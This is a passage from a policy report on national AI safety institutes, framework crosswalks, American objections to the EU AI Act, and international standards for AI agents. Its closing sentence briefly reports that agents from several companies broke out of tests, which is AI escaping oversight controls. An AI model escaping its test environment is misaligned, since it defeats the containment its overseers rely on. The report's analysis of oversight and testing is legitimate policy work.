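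Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years. It is part of the federal industry department and shares its research with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that funds scientists across universities. Canada also planned an AI law to accompany the institute, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. As a result, Canada has no AI regulator to receive the institute's findings.

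Australia's institute, the newest of the six, has A$29.9 million over four years. Its job is to assess new AI capabilities and risks and help ministers and existing regulators respond to them. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force.

India's institute follows a "hub and spoke" model, in which a small central office coordinates projects at universities and companies. Before announcing it, the electronics and IT ministry consulted firms including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and shifted the plan from regulation towards setting standards and identifying risks. The ministry wanted research that uses Indian data and reflects the country's languages and social conditions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may well answer it in Tamil, and an institute in London or Washington is unlikely to test for this. The international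 network of institutes met in India in February 2026, but India is not among the ten members that Japan's institute listed that July.

None of these four mandates contains an instruction to support or oppose foreign AI laws, and we found no statement by any of the institutes on a particular foreign law. Their governments' domestic choices are also weak evidence of a position on rules abroad. A country that prefers voluntary rules at home, as Singapore does, may not object to strict ones in Europe, particularly if its companies can find out cheaply what those rules require.

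### How one framework maps onto another

A crosswalk is a table that lists the requirements of one framework beside the matching requirements of another. The American framework in these tables is usually NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide with recommendations under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In October 2023, Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk between the American framework and AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. Japan and NIST published two more in 2024. The first compared the terms used in the American framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and the second compared their contents.

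Security shows how the method works. One item under "measure" in the American framework is to evaluate the security and resilience of an AI system and document the result. One principle in the Japanese guidelines calls for both reasonable security measures, given the technology of the time, and attention to new methods of attack. Someone comparing the two would match the American item to the first part of the Japanese principle. The second part is about keeping up with changes, so its closest match is the American item under "manage" on plans to monitor a system after release. A company that already has both sets of records for its American customers can reuse them in Japan and need only check for gaps.

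Some requirements in one framework have no equivalent in the other. The Japanese guidelines include fair competition and education among their ten common principles, but neither is among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the American framework. An accurate crosswalk leaves those cells empty or explains the difference. A match shows only that the two texts contain similar requirements. It does not oblige a regulator to accept the other country's evidence, and two organisations can interpret "reasonable" very differently.

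Crosswalks also cannot reconcile different computation thresholds. At 3 × 10^25 operations, the Californian company in the earlier example is over the EU's threshold but under the 10^26 that California and South Korea use. It would have extra duties in Germany but no equivalent ones in South Korea. Japan has not chosen a threshold. One comment at the working group's first meeting was that developers will need less computation as methods improve, so the law should also include a measure of what a model can do.

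As more guides and test sets appear, the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, and ten frameworks already make 45 pairs. The Japanese institute has therefore been working on a standard procedure for comparing them, which it calls a "resource cross-walk", so that people who compare different documents use the same method.

### The case for compatibility

A government that hosts few leading developers has little to gain from judging other countries' laws. If Singapore's institute called the EU's AI Act excessive, the EU would not change it. Praising the Act would not make American developers behave any better in Singapore. But Singapore can affect how much work it takes to obey several laws at once. The amount of work determines whether a developer bothers with a small market, how soon it releases a model there, and how many of its engineers have time to answer the local institute's questions.

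The hypothetical uplift experiment needed 80 volunteers. If six countries each insisted on their own version, the developer would need 480 volunteers and would get six results that are hard to compare. If the six agreed on one method and pooled the effort, the same 480 people would give a single estimate with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points instead of 19. Compatible rules can therefore improve the evidence as well as save money. An institute with 30 staff can realistically cover more than a few dangers only by borrowing sound methods.

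Local exporters benefit too. A Japanese manufacturer that sells AI-equipped robots in Germany has to satisfy European rules, whatever the Japanese government thinks of them. It needs someone to explain those rules in terms of the guidelines it already follows.

Companies made the same case to Japan's working group in November. Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including reports on serious incidents, and asked that one evaluation and one report be valid in every country. It proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme the G7 began in 2023, count towards any legal duty in Japan. Google wanted incident reporting to match existing rules on cyber incidents, but warned against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer owned by SoftBank, cared more that the rules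 bind foreign providers as firmly as domestic ones.

Anthropic and Google both ask for compatible rules, but Anthropic's version would add duties and let a company meet them only once, while Google's would keep the duties few. A government that agrees with both companies that rules should fit together must still decide how strict those rules should be.

### Whose rules become the common ones?

The objection to compatibility is that it favours the largest market. Comparisons with the Japanese guidelines usually start from the American NIST framework, because that is the one most developers already know, and the starting point determines what counts as a gap. A recommendation found only in the Japanese guidelines looks like an extra burden on companies, while one found only in the NIST framework looks like a Japanese omission. Over several rounds of revision, ministers who want to please foreign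 investors will be tempted to delete the extra recommendations and add the missing ones. The smaller country would then have adopted the larger one's priorities without a debate in its parliament.

Japan shows signs of this pressure. The November outline gives the burden on global companies as a reason to harmonise with foreign rules, and the thresholds Japanese officials compared were European and American. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that several of the outline's provisions overlap with what the companies had requested a week earlier, although that may only mean the requests were reasonable.

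The two largest markets disagree, however, which gives smaller countries some room to design their own rules. Japan can take the idea of a reporting deadline from American states and reach over foreign providers from Europe, and add a test of local use that depends on conditions in Japan. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), a draft of the plan approved in July, calls for "AI Sovereignty" and for avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company. The same passage promises interoperability with like-minded countries. In its work on certifying AI products, the institute is looking for what its report calls a "winning scenario for Japan". This language suggests that Japan does not regard common rules as neutral and intends to write some of them.

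The objection is much stronger for some kinds of compatibility than for others. Japan gives up very little if it accepts the same incident form as California, or lets a company meet a 15-day deadline with a report it has already filed elsewhere within 72 hours. It would give up more by copying a threshold, because the threshold determines which companies have duties. Comparing definitions falls in between. An institute can reasonably handle forms and test methods on its own, but a minister should have to defend in parliament a threshold copied from another country.

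### China's association and its proposed world body

China is not part of the network and is usually left out of these comparisons. Its counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. The association is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a new government agency. Its stated purpose is to represent China in exchanges with AI safety institutes abroad. It has no regulatory role, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the country's rules on public AI services.

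The association's form lets foreign scientists talk to Chinese researchers about testing without formally negotiating with the Chinese government. It also makes it difficult to know whom the association speaks for. Its members have their own employers and research programmes, and one member's view is not necessarily Chinese policy.

No statement by the association on a foreign AI law was found. The Chinese government, however, used its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 to oppose exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as barriers that states create through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase clearly fits American export controls on advanced chips. It fits laws such as the EU's AI Act much less well, because the Act sets conditions for selling a product and applies to European companies too.

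In July 2025, at an AI conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Li warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. China wants states to work out common rules in the new organization, whereas Japan and Singapore compare rules that national governments have already written.

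Most countries have no institute that could compare frameworks, and Kenya is the only African member of the ten-member network. The proposal addresses a real complaint that countries without such an institute use the same models as everyone else but have almost no say in how others test them. A body open to all of these countries could give them a say.

But the worry about the largest market applies here as well. An organisation that China proposes, hosts and helps to fund could write Chinese preferences into its standards, just as a crosswalk can bring in American ones, and members that depend on Chinese computing equipment would find it awkward to object. The organisation would also have little influence over American developers without the US government's cooperation, which looks unlikely after President Trump's speech at the UN.

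## Are foreign AI laws trade barriers, and who contests them?

The US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, object to the EU's AI Act on trade grounds. They argue that the Act costs American companies more than it costs their competitors, that its cost exceeds its benefit, and that China gains as a result. The possible gain to China is a large part of why the US government cares, but it has no bearing on whether the Act obstructs imports more than its aims require.

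### Who pays for the AI Act?

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, bases ITIF's case mainly on market shares. American chatbots receive more than 95% of chatbot traffic in Europe. Twelve developers have probably trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Seven of them are American and one is European.

These shares explain why American companies would pay most of the cost, but they don't show that the Act treats them unfairly. If a country that imports nearly all its fruit bans a pesticide, foreign growers will bear nearly all the cost, even though the ban applies equally to domestic growers. Under the Act, Mistral, in Paris, has the same duties as a Californian developer with a similar model. So do the four developers in Nagrath's count that are neither American nor European.

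The Chamber's testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025 gives more direct evidence of discrimination. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) pointed out that companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The draft code of practice for general-purpose models also had lighter requirements for small firms, which Heather feared were meant to favour European companies over American ones. The Act has no procedure for recognising another country's AI law as equivalent, so a company may have to prove the same thing again in each market.

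Requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU does treat them differently, but only slightly, since a European developer already has an office that the Commission can write to. The lighter rules for small firms are open to American start-ups too, although they probably favour Europe, which has few large developers. The complaint that the EU does not recognise American measures as equivalent would be stronger if the United States had a comparable federal law. Without one, the EU has little to recognise beyond voluntary testing and the laws of a few states.

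Nagrath has a better point about fines. The Act sets its maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, which includes non-AI income. Microsoft's turnover was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while Nagrath puts its projected AI revenue at $13 billion a year, less than 5% of the total. The Act's highest ceiling, 7% for the most serious violations, would be $19.7 billion, more than Microsoft's projected annual AI revenue. The ceiling for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion.

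The same formula applies to a European conglomerate with a small AI division, so it does not single out American companies. The EU can also reply that a fine based on AI revenue alone would have little effect on a company of Microsoft's size. Still, the formula is hardest on companies that sell mostly outside Europe, and the leading American developers sell all over the world.

### What the cost figures measure

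Heather did not estimate what the AI Act costs companies, but other critics offer four figures. Three appear in another ITIF article, *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (Wooster, 2026). The fourth comes from a submission by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements.

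| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from | Does it cover the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590,000 engineering hours | Meta's work to comply with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms | A technology trade association | No |
| 83% of fines | American companies' share of fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A think tank's article on those fines | No |
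| $6.7 billion in 2024 | EU fines on American technology companies | An earlier ITIF article | No |
| More than $100 million a year | Direct cost to major American technology firms of each of several EU laws | ICLE's own submission | Yes, partly as a forecast |

Wooster's figures show that EU digital law can be expensive, but they cannot be applied directly to the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act requires companies to change how their products work with competitors' products. Most of the AI Act's duties for model developers concern documentation, testing and security, and developers of frontier models already do some of that work for their own reasons.

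Wooster also makes the GDPR fines look more lopsided than they are. He compares the American share of the fines, 83%, with the American share of the EU's imports of information and communications services, 10%. But an American company can serve Europeans through a subsidiary in Ireland, and those sales do not count as imports from the United States.

Of the four estimates, only ICLE's includes the AI Act. It refers to costs that each law "imposes or is likely to impose", but it is unclear whether the $100 million is the cost to each firm or to all of them together. A $100 million cost to a single firm would be less than 0.04% of Microsoft's turnover, but a serious expense for a start-up. ICLE expects indirect costs, such as late product launches and lost investment, to be much larger. That is plausible, but such costs are harder to measure because nobody can observe the products a company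 would have launched under a different law.

### Is the protection worth the price?

Heather argued that the Act adds little because the EU's consumer protection and product liability laws already apply to AI. He also warned that it could do harm, because the draft code would have sent sensitive details about models to the EU AI Office, and he doubted that the Office could protect them from theft.

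The worry about theft deserves an answer, particularly now that the Commission can ask for a model's weights. Anyone who stole them from Brussels could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The argument about existing law is weaker, because liability law mostly helps people after they have been harmed and can identify who was responsible. It is of limited use against an attacker who used a model to shut down a hospital and left no trace, whereas the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk model to look for that danger in advance.

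Nobody has the two numbers needed to tell whether the Act's benefit exceeds its cost. If the seven American developers each spend $100 million a year complying with the Act, the total is $700 million. To justify that cost by preventing a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage, the Act would have to lower the yearly chance of such an attack by 7 percentage points, which would be a large effect for paperwork and testing. For an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, a reduction of 0.7 points would be enough. The critics have estimated part of the cost and left out the benefit, so their conclusion doesn't follow from their figures. The Act's defenders haven't shown that it lowers the risk by any particular amount.

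In EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (2026), American campaigners urged the EU to "hold firm" on its digital regulations and objected to the Trump administration's habit of treating laws on personal data and digital rights as attacks on American business. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, takes a similar view. In *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, St. Louis (2026) argues that countries should be free to protect rights and consumer safety without facing challenges meant only to raise corporate profits.

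A government can reasonably accept higher costs for safety than its neighbour would. The trade argument is much more convincing against a particular duty that costs a lot and protects nobody, such as a second test that repeats the first, than against having an AI law at all.

The Chamber is concerned about more than exports. Heather told the subcommittee that the EU's approach was spreading to Canada, Brazil, and American states including Colorado and California. A Colorado law is not a foreign trade barrier, so this part of the testimony is an argument about how strictly Americans should regulate AI at home.

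### Does China gain?

Nagrath argues that Chinese developers face no comparable burden because they sell so little in Europe. Chinese chatbots have 0.03% of the European market, and only 2% of German companies that use AI rely on DeepSeek, while more than 76% rely on American models. Chinese companies can put the money they save on compliance into research, or into winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

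But the Act also applies to Chinese providers, and a company has to document and test a model however many European customers it has. The cost per customer is therefore higher for a company with few customers. A Chinese developer might decide that Europe is not worth the expense, which would leave the market to American companies. Nagrath's figures fit that possibility at least as well as they fit the claim that the Act helps China.

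Wooster cites a RAND study in which Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A cheap and capable product is a simpler explanation for this rise than the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, and the largest gains were in developing countries, where the Act does not apply.

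A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. Answering a regulator's questions takes engineers' time away from improving models, and American companies have more such questions to answer. How much this matters to the race with China depends on the size of the burden, and an estimate of that is still missing.

### The letter about the code of practice

The clearest American objection to a specific set of AI rules came in April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission about the draft code of practice. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reports that several European governments also received the letter. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* quotes the mission's description of the code as "excessively burdensome".

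News reports differed on what the mission wanted. Agence Europe reported a demand that the Commission withdraw the code. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported a narrower objection, that the Commission should not adopt the code in its current form. Another draft was due within days, so a demand for changes would have been much easier to meet than a demand for withdrawal. One leading AI scientist advised the drafters to treat the letter as helpful suggestions, according to MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*.

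The Commission published the final code that July, about two months later than planned (Lewis Silkin, 2025). Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had. It signed, as did other American developers, but repeated its concern that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

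The letter may have contributed to the changes, but American companies were also lobbying on their own behalf. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few of the largest companies privileged access during the drafting. Because the companies and their government were pushing in the same direction, there is no good way to tell which had more influence.

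### The Trade Representative's list

Each spring, USTR sends the president and Congress a report on foreign trade barriers. The latest, USTR (2026), came out on 31 March. USTR prepares the report with other government agencies and American embassies, and invites public comments, which is how it received ICLE's estimate.

St. Louis reports that the EU's AI Act is on the list, as it was in 2025, along with AI policies in five other jurisdictions. Most of the new entries are not safety laws. USTR objects to Japan's subsidies for domestic AI infrastructure and to rules in South Korea and Ecuador that favour local suppliers when the government buys technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) describes a new section on South Korea's alleged discrimination against American companies when it buys AI infrastructure.

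A purchasing rule that shuts out foreign bidders is a much more conventional trade barrier than a law that requires every developer to test its models. By listing them together, USTR makes the AI Act look more protectionist than it is. The list at least puts an official American objection to the Act on the public record, but it does not oblige the EU to change anything.

### Rubio's instructions to diplomats

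Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has twice in 2026 told American diplomats to oppose foreign rules that affect AI. His cable of 18 February instructed them to track proposals for laws restricting where companies may store or send personal data, and to "counter unnecessarily burdensome regulations", according to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). That phrase closely resembles the instruction Lutnick had given the US centre eight months earlier, but Rubio's example was the GDPR, not the AI Act.

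The second cable, dated 16 July, followed the administration's decision in June to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic responded by suspending the models worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but European politicians began to talk of an American "kill switch". The Jerusalem Post reports that Rubio told diplomats to rebut such talk and to argue that countries would waste money and effort by developing competing AI from scratch.

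Rubio also defended the American plan for testing models before release, arguing that a 30-day testing window for "a highly potent new technology" was not a kill switch. Europeans likewise defend the AI Act by arguing that powerful models justify some delay and inconvenience. The American scheme is voluntary, unlike the European law, but the cable still makes it harder for the administration to argue that safety checks before release are a pretext for protectionism.

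### Tariffs and trade deals

Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Doing Big Tech’s Bidding in Targeting Digital Regulations Worldwide* records that President Trump has threatened 100% tariffs over foreign digital services taxes, which are taxes on the revenue of large technology companies, not AI laws.

In October 2026, Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, warned of "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted American technology companies (Evans, 2026, *US Ambassador Warns EU Of ‘Devastating’ Retaliation Over Tech Restrictions*). His main targets were satellite spectrum and the Digital Markets Act, but he also urged Europe to give up its "regulatory mindset" on AI because of the race with China. He wondered aloud whether the EU was fining American companies to raise money. A French minister had recently given that suspicion some support by proposing to use €4.6 billion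 in fines on Google to reduce member states' contributions to the EU budget.

ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) goes further and proposes using the American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In a study for the French think tank Ifri, Velliet (2026) advises Europe against concessions, arguing that any concession would damage the EU's credibility and invite more instability. Velliet also argues that European companies should work out how much they depend on American technology before Washington uses that dependence as leverage.

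In summer 2025, the EU and the United States reached a framework agreement that averted an American tariff of 30% and European countermeasures on up to €93 billion of American exports. They added detail in a joint statement on 21 August. Covington (2026) notes that the agreement has no binding legal text, so each side can interpret it differently. A year later, the United States accused the EU of neglecting its promises, objecting to laws that make large companies responsible for environmental and social harm in their supply chains (CNA, *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments*, 2026).

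In Asia, the Trump administration has signed trade agreements with Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm. It has announced only frameworks for agreements with Japan, South Korea and India, which have AI safety institutes. St. Louis argues that Trump used the threat of tariffs to make countries sign deals aimed at many of the policies on USTR's list. The Supreme Court has since ruled those tariffs illegal, which weakens the threat, though the administration has turned to other legal grounds for tariffs. None of these agreements is known to include a commitment to change an AI safety law.

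| Foreign law or policy | American body that objected | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | US Mission to the EU, April 2025 | Withdrawal or changes; accounts differ | Final version published in July 2025; Google and other American developers signed |
| EU AI Act | USTR, 2025 and 2026 | Listed it as a trade barrier | EU delayed the high-risk rules but not its powers over general-purpose models |
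| Japanese AI subsidies; South Korean and Ecuadorian purchasing rules | USTR, 2026 | Listed them as trade barriers | No change found |
| GDPR and laws on storing data locally | State Department, February 2026 | Told diplomats to oppose such rules | GDPR still in force |
| "AI sovereignty" policies | State Department, July 2026 | Told diplomats to promote American AI instead | European politicians still calling for independence |
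| EU technology rules in general | US ambassador to the EU, October 2026 | An end to the "regulatory mindset", with a threat of retaliation | No change found |

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules is the most likely American success in the table, but there is little evidence that the US caused it. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* (2026) reports that European officials deny any foreign country influenced the proposal. It blames heavy lobbying by large technology companies, and also mentions rumours of talks with the Trump administration. European standards bodies were also late with their work, which was enough reason for a delay. If the US did influence the decision, it gained a delay to rules on recruitment software and medical devices, while the EU kept the rules that matter most to American developers of frontier models.

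USTR has said little about AI laws since the Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August. None of its press release titles from 25 September to 18 November 2026 mentions an AI law.

### Has the centre used its clause?

Embassies, trade officials and the State Department made all the objections in the table. We found no public statement by the US centre for or against a named foreign AI law, although opposing burdensome foreign regulation has been one of its tasks since June 2025.

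The search covered the centre's mandate page, its news lists from 2024 to November 2026, slides from March 2026, and the results of one web search for testimony by its officials. It did not cover responses to foreign governments' consultations, where a technical body would be most likely to comment on a draft law.

The centre's published work about other countries concerns their models. NIST's news list includes evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and a joint exercise with the British institute. One of the centre's priorities, according to slides NIST (2026) prepared for an update on its AI work, is to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". That could include arguing against foreign rules, but the slides go on to describe tests, guidelines and agreements with developers, and name no foreign law.

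The mission sent its letter on the code of practice about two months before Lutnick wrote the clause, so the letter cannot be an example of the clause being applied. The government therefore did not need the clause to object to European AI rules.

Elsewhere in NIST and the Commerce Department, officials have dealt with specific foreign laws in a neutral or even helpful way. Before the EU passed the AI Act, NIST published a comparison of its own risk framework with the proposed text. The International Trade Administration, which helps American exporters, tells companies when South Korea's AI Basic Act requires them to appoint a local representative. One trigger is a million average daily users in the country, and another is total revenue of about $662 million in the previous year.

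The centre could still have contested foreign AI laws in private. USTR consults other agencies when it compiles its list of trade barriers, so the centre's staff could have supplied a paragraph on the AI Act that later appeared under USTR's name. They could also have briefed diplomats or raised objections in meetings with foreign officials. The public record may also leave out some of the centre's work. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings. Any halt was partial or temporary, because the news list includes an August item on a Chinese model.

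In more than a year, the clause has had no visible effect on what the centre publishes. The most likely reason is that the centre is small and the State Department and USTR are better equipped to press foreign governments. Foreign officials still have reason to be wary of the clause, because a commerce secretary could ask the centre to act on it at any time.

### The agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

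The same administration has also given the centre more cooperative work abroad. In autumn 2025 it signed separate "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea, covering AI and other fields such as quantum computing. Each deal includes joint work for the two countries' institutes.

The British deal is the most specific. According to The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the American and British institutes are to share good practice in measuring AI models and developing standards for them, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and lend each other staff. They have continued to work together. NIST's slides from March 2026 list the British institute among the centre's partners, and the joint exercise on the news list came later that year.

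The purpose is more commercial with Japan. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents a "refocused" partnership between the institutes alongside a plan for the two countries to coordinate their AI exports. This is somewhat at odds with the Japanese institute's description of itself as a neutral third party, although its staff can compare test methods with Americans without promoting exports. MeriTalk reports that the American and South Korean institutes are to work on aligning global standards. Neither Asian deal is legally binding (McKenzie, 2025, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*).

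These descriptions assign the institutes scientific and technical tasks, and do not require the British, Japanese or South Korean institute to oppose any country's AI law. But the deals give the centre regular contact with the people who advise those governments on testing, so an American scientist who thinks a proposed Korean test is wasteful will have a chance to say so. If the Koreans then change the test, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the scientist was following the clause or giving good advice.

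The Commerce Department also runs the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. Neither the centre's mandate nor its March 2026 slides mention a role for it in the program. Foreign buyers might well want the centre's test results before choosing a model, and providing them would fit its priority of supporting the adoption of American AI abroad. In that role, the centre would be testing products that its own department promotes.

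## Do shared technical standards replace national law or support it?

A government can also influence a foreign AI law by helping to write the technical standards the law relies on, without objecting to the law itself. In his 2025 list, Lutnick told the US centre both to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Two committees write most of the formal standards discussed here. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, run a joint AI committee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, run JTC 21, which writes the standards for the EU's AI Act. According to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July and was developing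 another 48, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35. NIST usually works at an earlier stage, publishing voluntary guidelines that American experts can take to the international committees.

### From an institute's draft to a law

In the example of the two invented countries, before Sudmark passes its 20-point limit on attacker uplift, Norland's institute publishes the method of the earlier uplift experiment, with 40 volunteers in each group, as a draft guideline. The institute asks for comments, but nobody else has to use the method.

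Norland's national standards body then proposes the method to SC 42, where experts from the member countries revise it until they reach consensus. Consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points, and it does not require unanimity. The countries then vote, with one vote each. Under ISO and IEC rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 participating countries vote, the draft needs 27 votes in favour and fails if 11 or more votes are against.

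The published standard is still voluntary. But Sudmark's parliament, which has no testers of its own, adds a sentence to its AI law requiring developers to measure uplift with the international method. This makes the standard legally binding in Sudmark.

Whether the model passes Sudmark's 20-point limit depends on the rule for handling uncertainty, which the parliament probably never debated. The experiment measured an uplift of 30 points, with a plausible range of 11 to 49. Suppose Norland's experts persuaded the committee that a model exceeds a limit only if the whole range lies above it. The model then passes, because the range starts at 11. For the model to fail with the same measured uplift, Sudmark would need about 145 volunteers in each group.

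Under the opposite rule, a model would pass only if the whole range lay below the limit. This model would fail, and so would one with a measured uplift of 5 points, because its range would reach about 22. One line of the standard can therefore make Sudmark's law very lenient or very strict. Norland's experts never had to criticise the law, and they may sincerely have thought their rule was statistically better.

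### A trade dispute over the test

Suppose Sudmark's regulators notice the problem, replace the rule with the stricter one and ban a model from Norland. Norland takes the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* calls a mandatory product rule a "technical regulation" and a voluntary one a "standard". These are the provisions that matter most in the example:

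| Article | What it provides | Effect on Sudmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | A regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, such as national security or human safety | Norland can argue that a milder rule would protect Sudmark just as well |
| 2.4 | Governments must base regulations on relevant international standards, including ones close to completion, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate | Sudmark must justify replacing the statistical rule |
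| 2.5 | If a regulation serves a listed objective and follows international standards, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle, though a complainant can rebut this | Sudmark had this protection until it changed the rule |
| 2.9 | A government that departs from international standards must notify other members and consider their comments if trade may suffer significantly | Norland can object before the change takes effect |
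| 14 | Members can use the WTO's dispute procedure, and a panel may appoint technical experts | The experts might have to compare the two statistical rules |

Norland's work in SC 42 therefore helps it again. Sudmark can keep a lenient test and benefit from the presumption, but it would have to defend a stricter one.

Despite the presumption, Norland could challenge the 20-point limit under Article 2.2, because its standard covers how to measure uplift but not how much is too much. In reply, Sudmark could cite the agreement's preamble, which recognises that a country may protect health and safety "at the levels it considers appropriate", provided that it does not discriminate arbitrarily.

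The presumption also requires an *international* standard, and the agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. CEN and CENELEC are regional by that definition, and a NIST guideline is national, so Europeans and Americans both have a reason to take their own texts to ISO and IEC. A coalition of like-minded governments that excluded China, a WTO member, would not meet the definition either.

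The biggest doubt is whether the agreement covers frontier models, because it applies to products and excludes services. A surgical robot that uses AI is clearly a product, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. The agreement fits the AI Act's rules for AI in medical devices, toys and lifts much better than the Act's rules for the models that the institutes mostly test.

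### NIST as the American enquiry point

Under Article 10.1, every WTO member must have an enquiry point that answers other members' questions about its technical rules. NIST runs the American one. According to its *U.S. Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Enquiry Point and Notification Authority*, NIST obtains the full texts of foreign proposals and sends comments from American companies and other interested parties to the government concerned and to US trade agencies. When foreign governments comment on proposed American rules, NIST puts the comments on the public record and forwards them to the responsible agencies.

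NIST is also the notification authority, so its staff look through federal and state proposals for measures that the United States must report to the WTO. USTR's *Technical Barriers to Trade* assigns trade talks and policy coordination on these barriers to one of USTR's own offices.

NIST could therefore send Brussels or Seoul an American objection to a foreign AI rule that is neither its own opinion nor the US centre's, because in this role it mainly forwards messages from others. Such a letter would not be evidence that the centre had acted on its clause about foreign regulation.

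### The case for standards in place of law

Taken together, Lutnick's instructions most naturally suggest that voluntary standards will make foreign AI laws unnecessary, though no American official quoted here has promised this. Industry groups want something similar. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, has urged policymakers to encourage industry-led standards for AI agents, alongside risk-based governance and stronger transparency.

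The people who build a system usually know best how it fails, and they can revise a test faster than a parliament can amend a law. Developers in different countries can also adopt a voluntary standard without a treaty. If hospitals and banks everywhere require the same security test in their contracts, a developer runs it once. A foreign government then has less reason to legislate if it sees that most developers already pass.

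Voluntary standards should work much better for making AI systems compatible than for making them safe, unless customers or insurers insist on safety tests. On the internet, browsers and servers from rival companies work together because they follow shared protocols that no parliament had to impose. Companies have a strong reason to follow these protocols, because a product that ignores them can't connect to anyone else's. They have less reason to run an expensive safety test, since skipping it saves money and may let them release a model sooner. Even pressure from customers may not protect everyone, because the victims of a cyberattack are often people who never bought the model.

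### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US centre's main standards project covers both compatibility and security. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February 2026, warns that if agents cannot work reliably with other systems, developers could face a "fragmented ecosystem" and have few users. The centre runs the project with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and other agencies.

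The project has three parts. NIST is to help industry write standards for agents and maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. The National Science Foundation is to fund open-source protocols, which are shared rules for communication that anyone can use and modify. NIST is also to research agent security and identity, including how a bank's computer could verify whose agent it is dealing with and what that agent is allowed to do.

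NIST began by asking for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about identity by 2 April. It also planned meetings, starting in April, on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. The February version of the project's web page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), lists these requests and meetings but no finished guideline or standard.

NIST has since published related work. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. That month NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the NSA also released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate highly capable agents. gHale (2026) explains in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices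 are aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. They are timely because agents from several companies broke out of tests this year.

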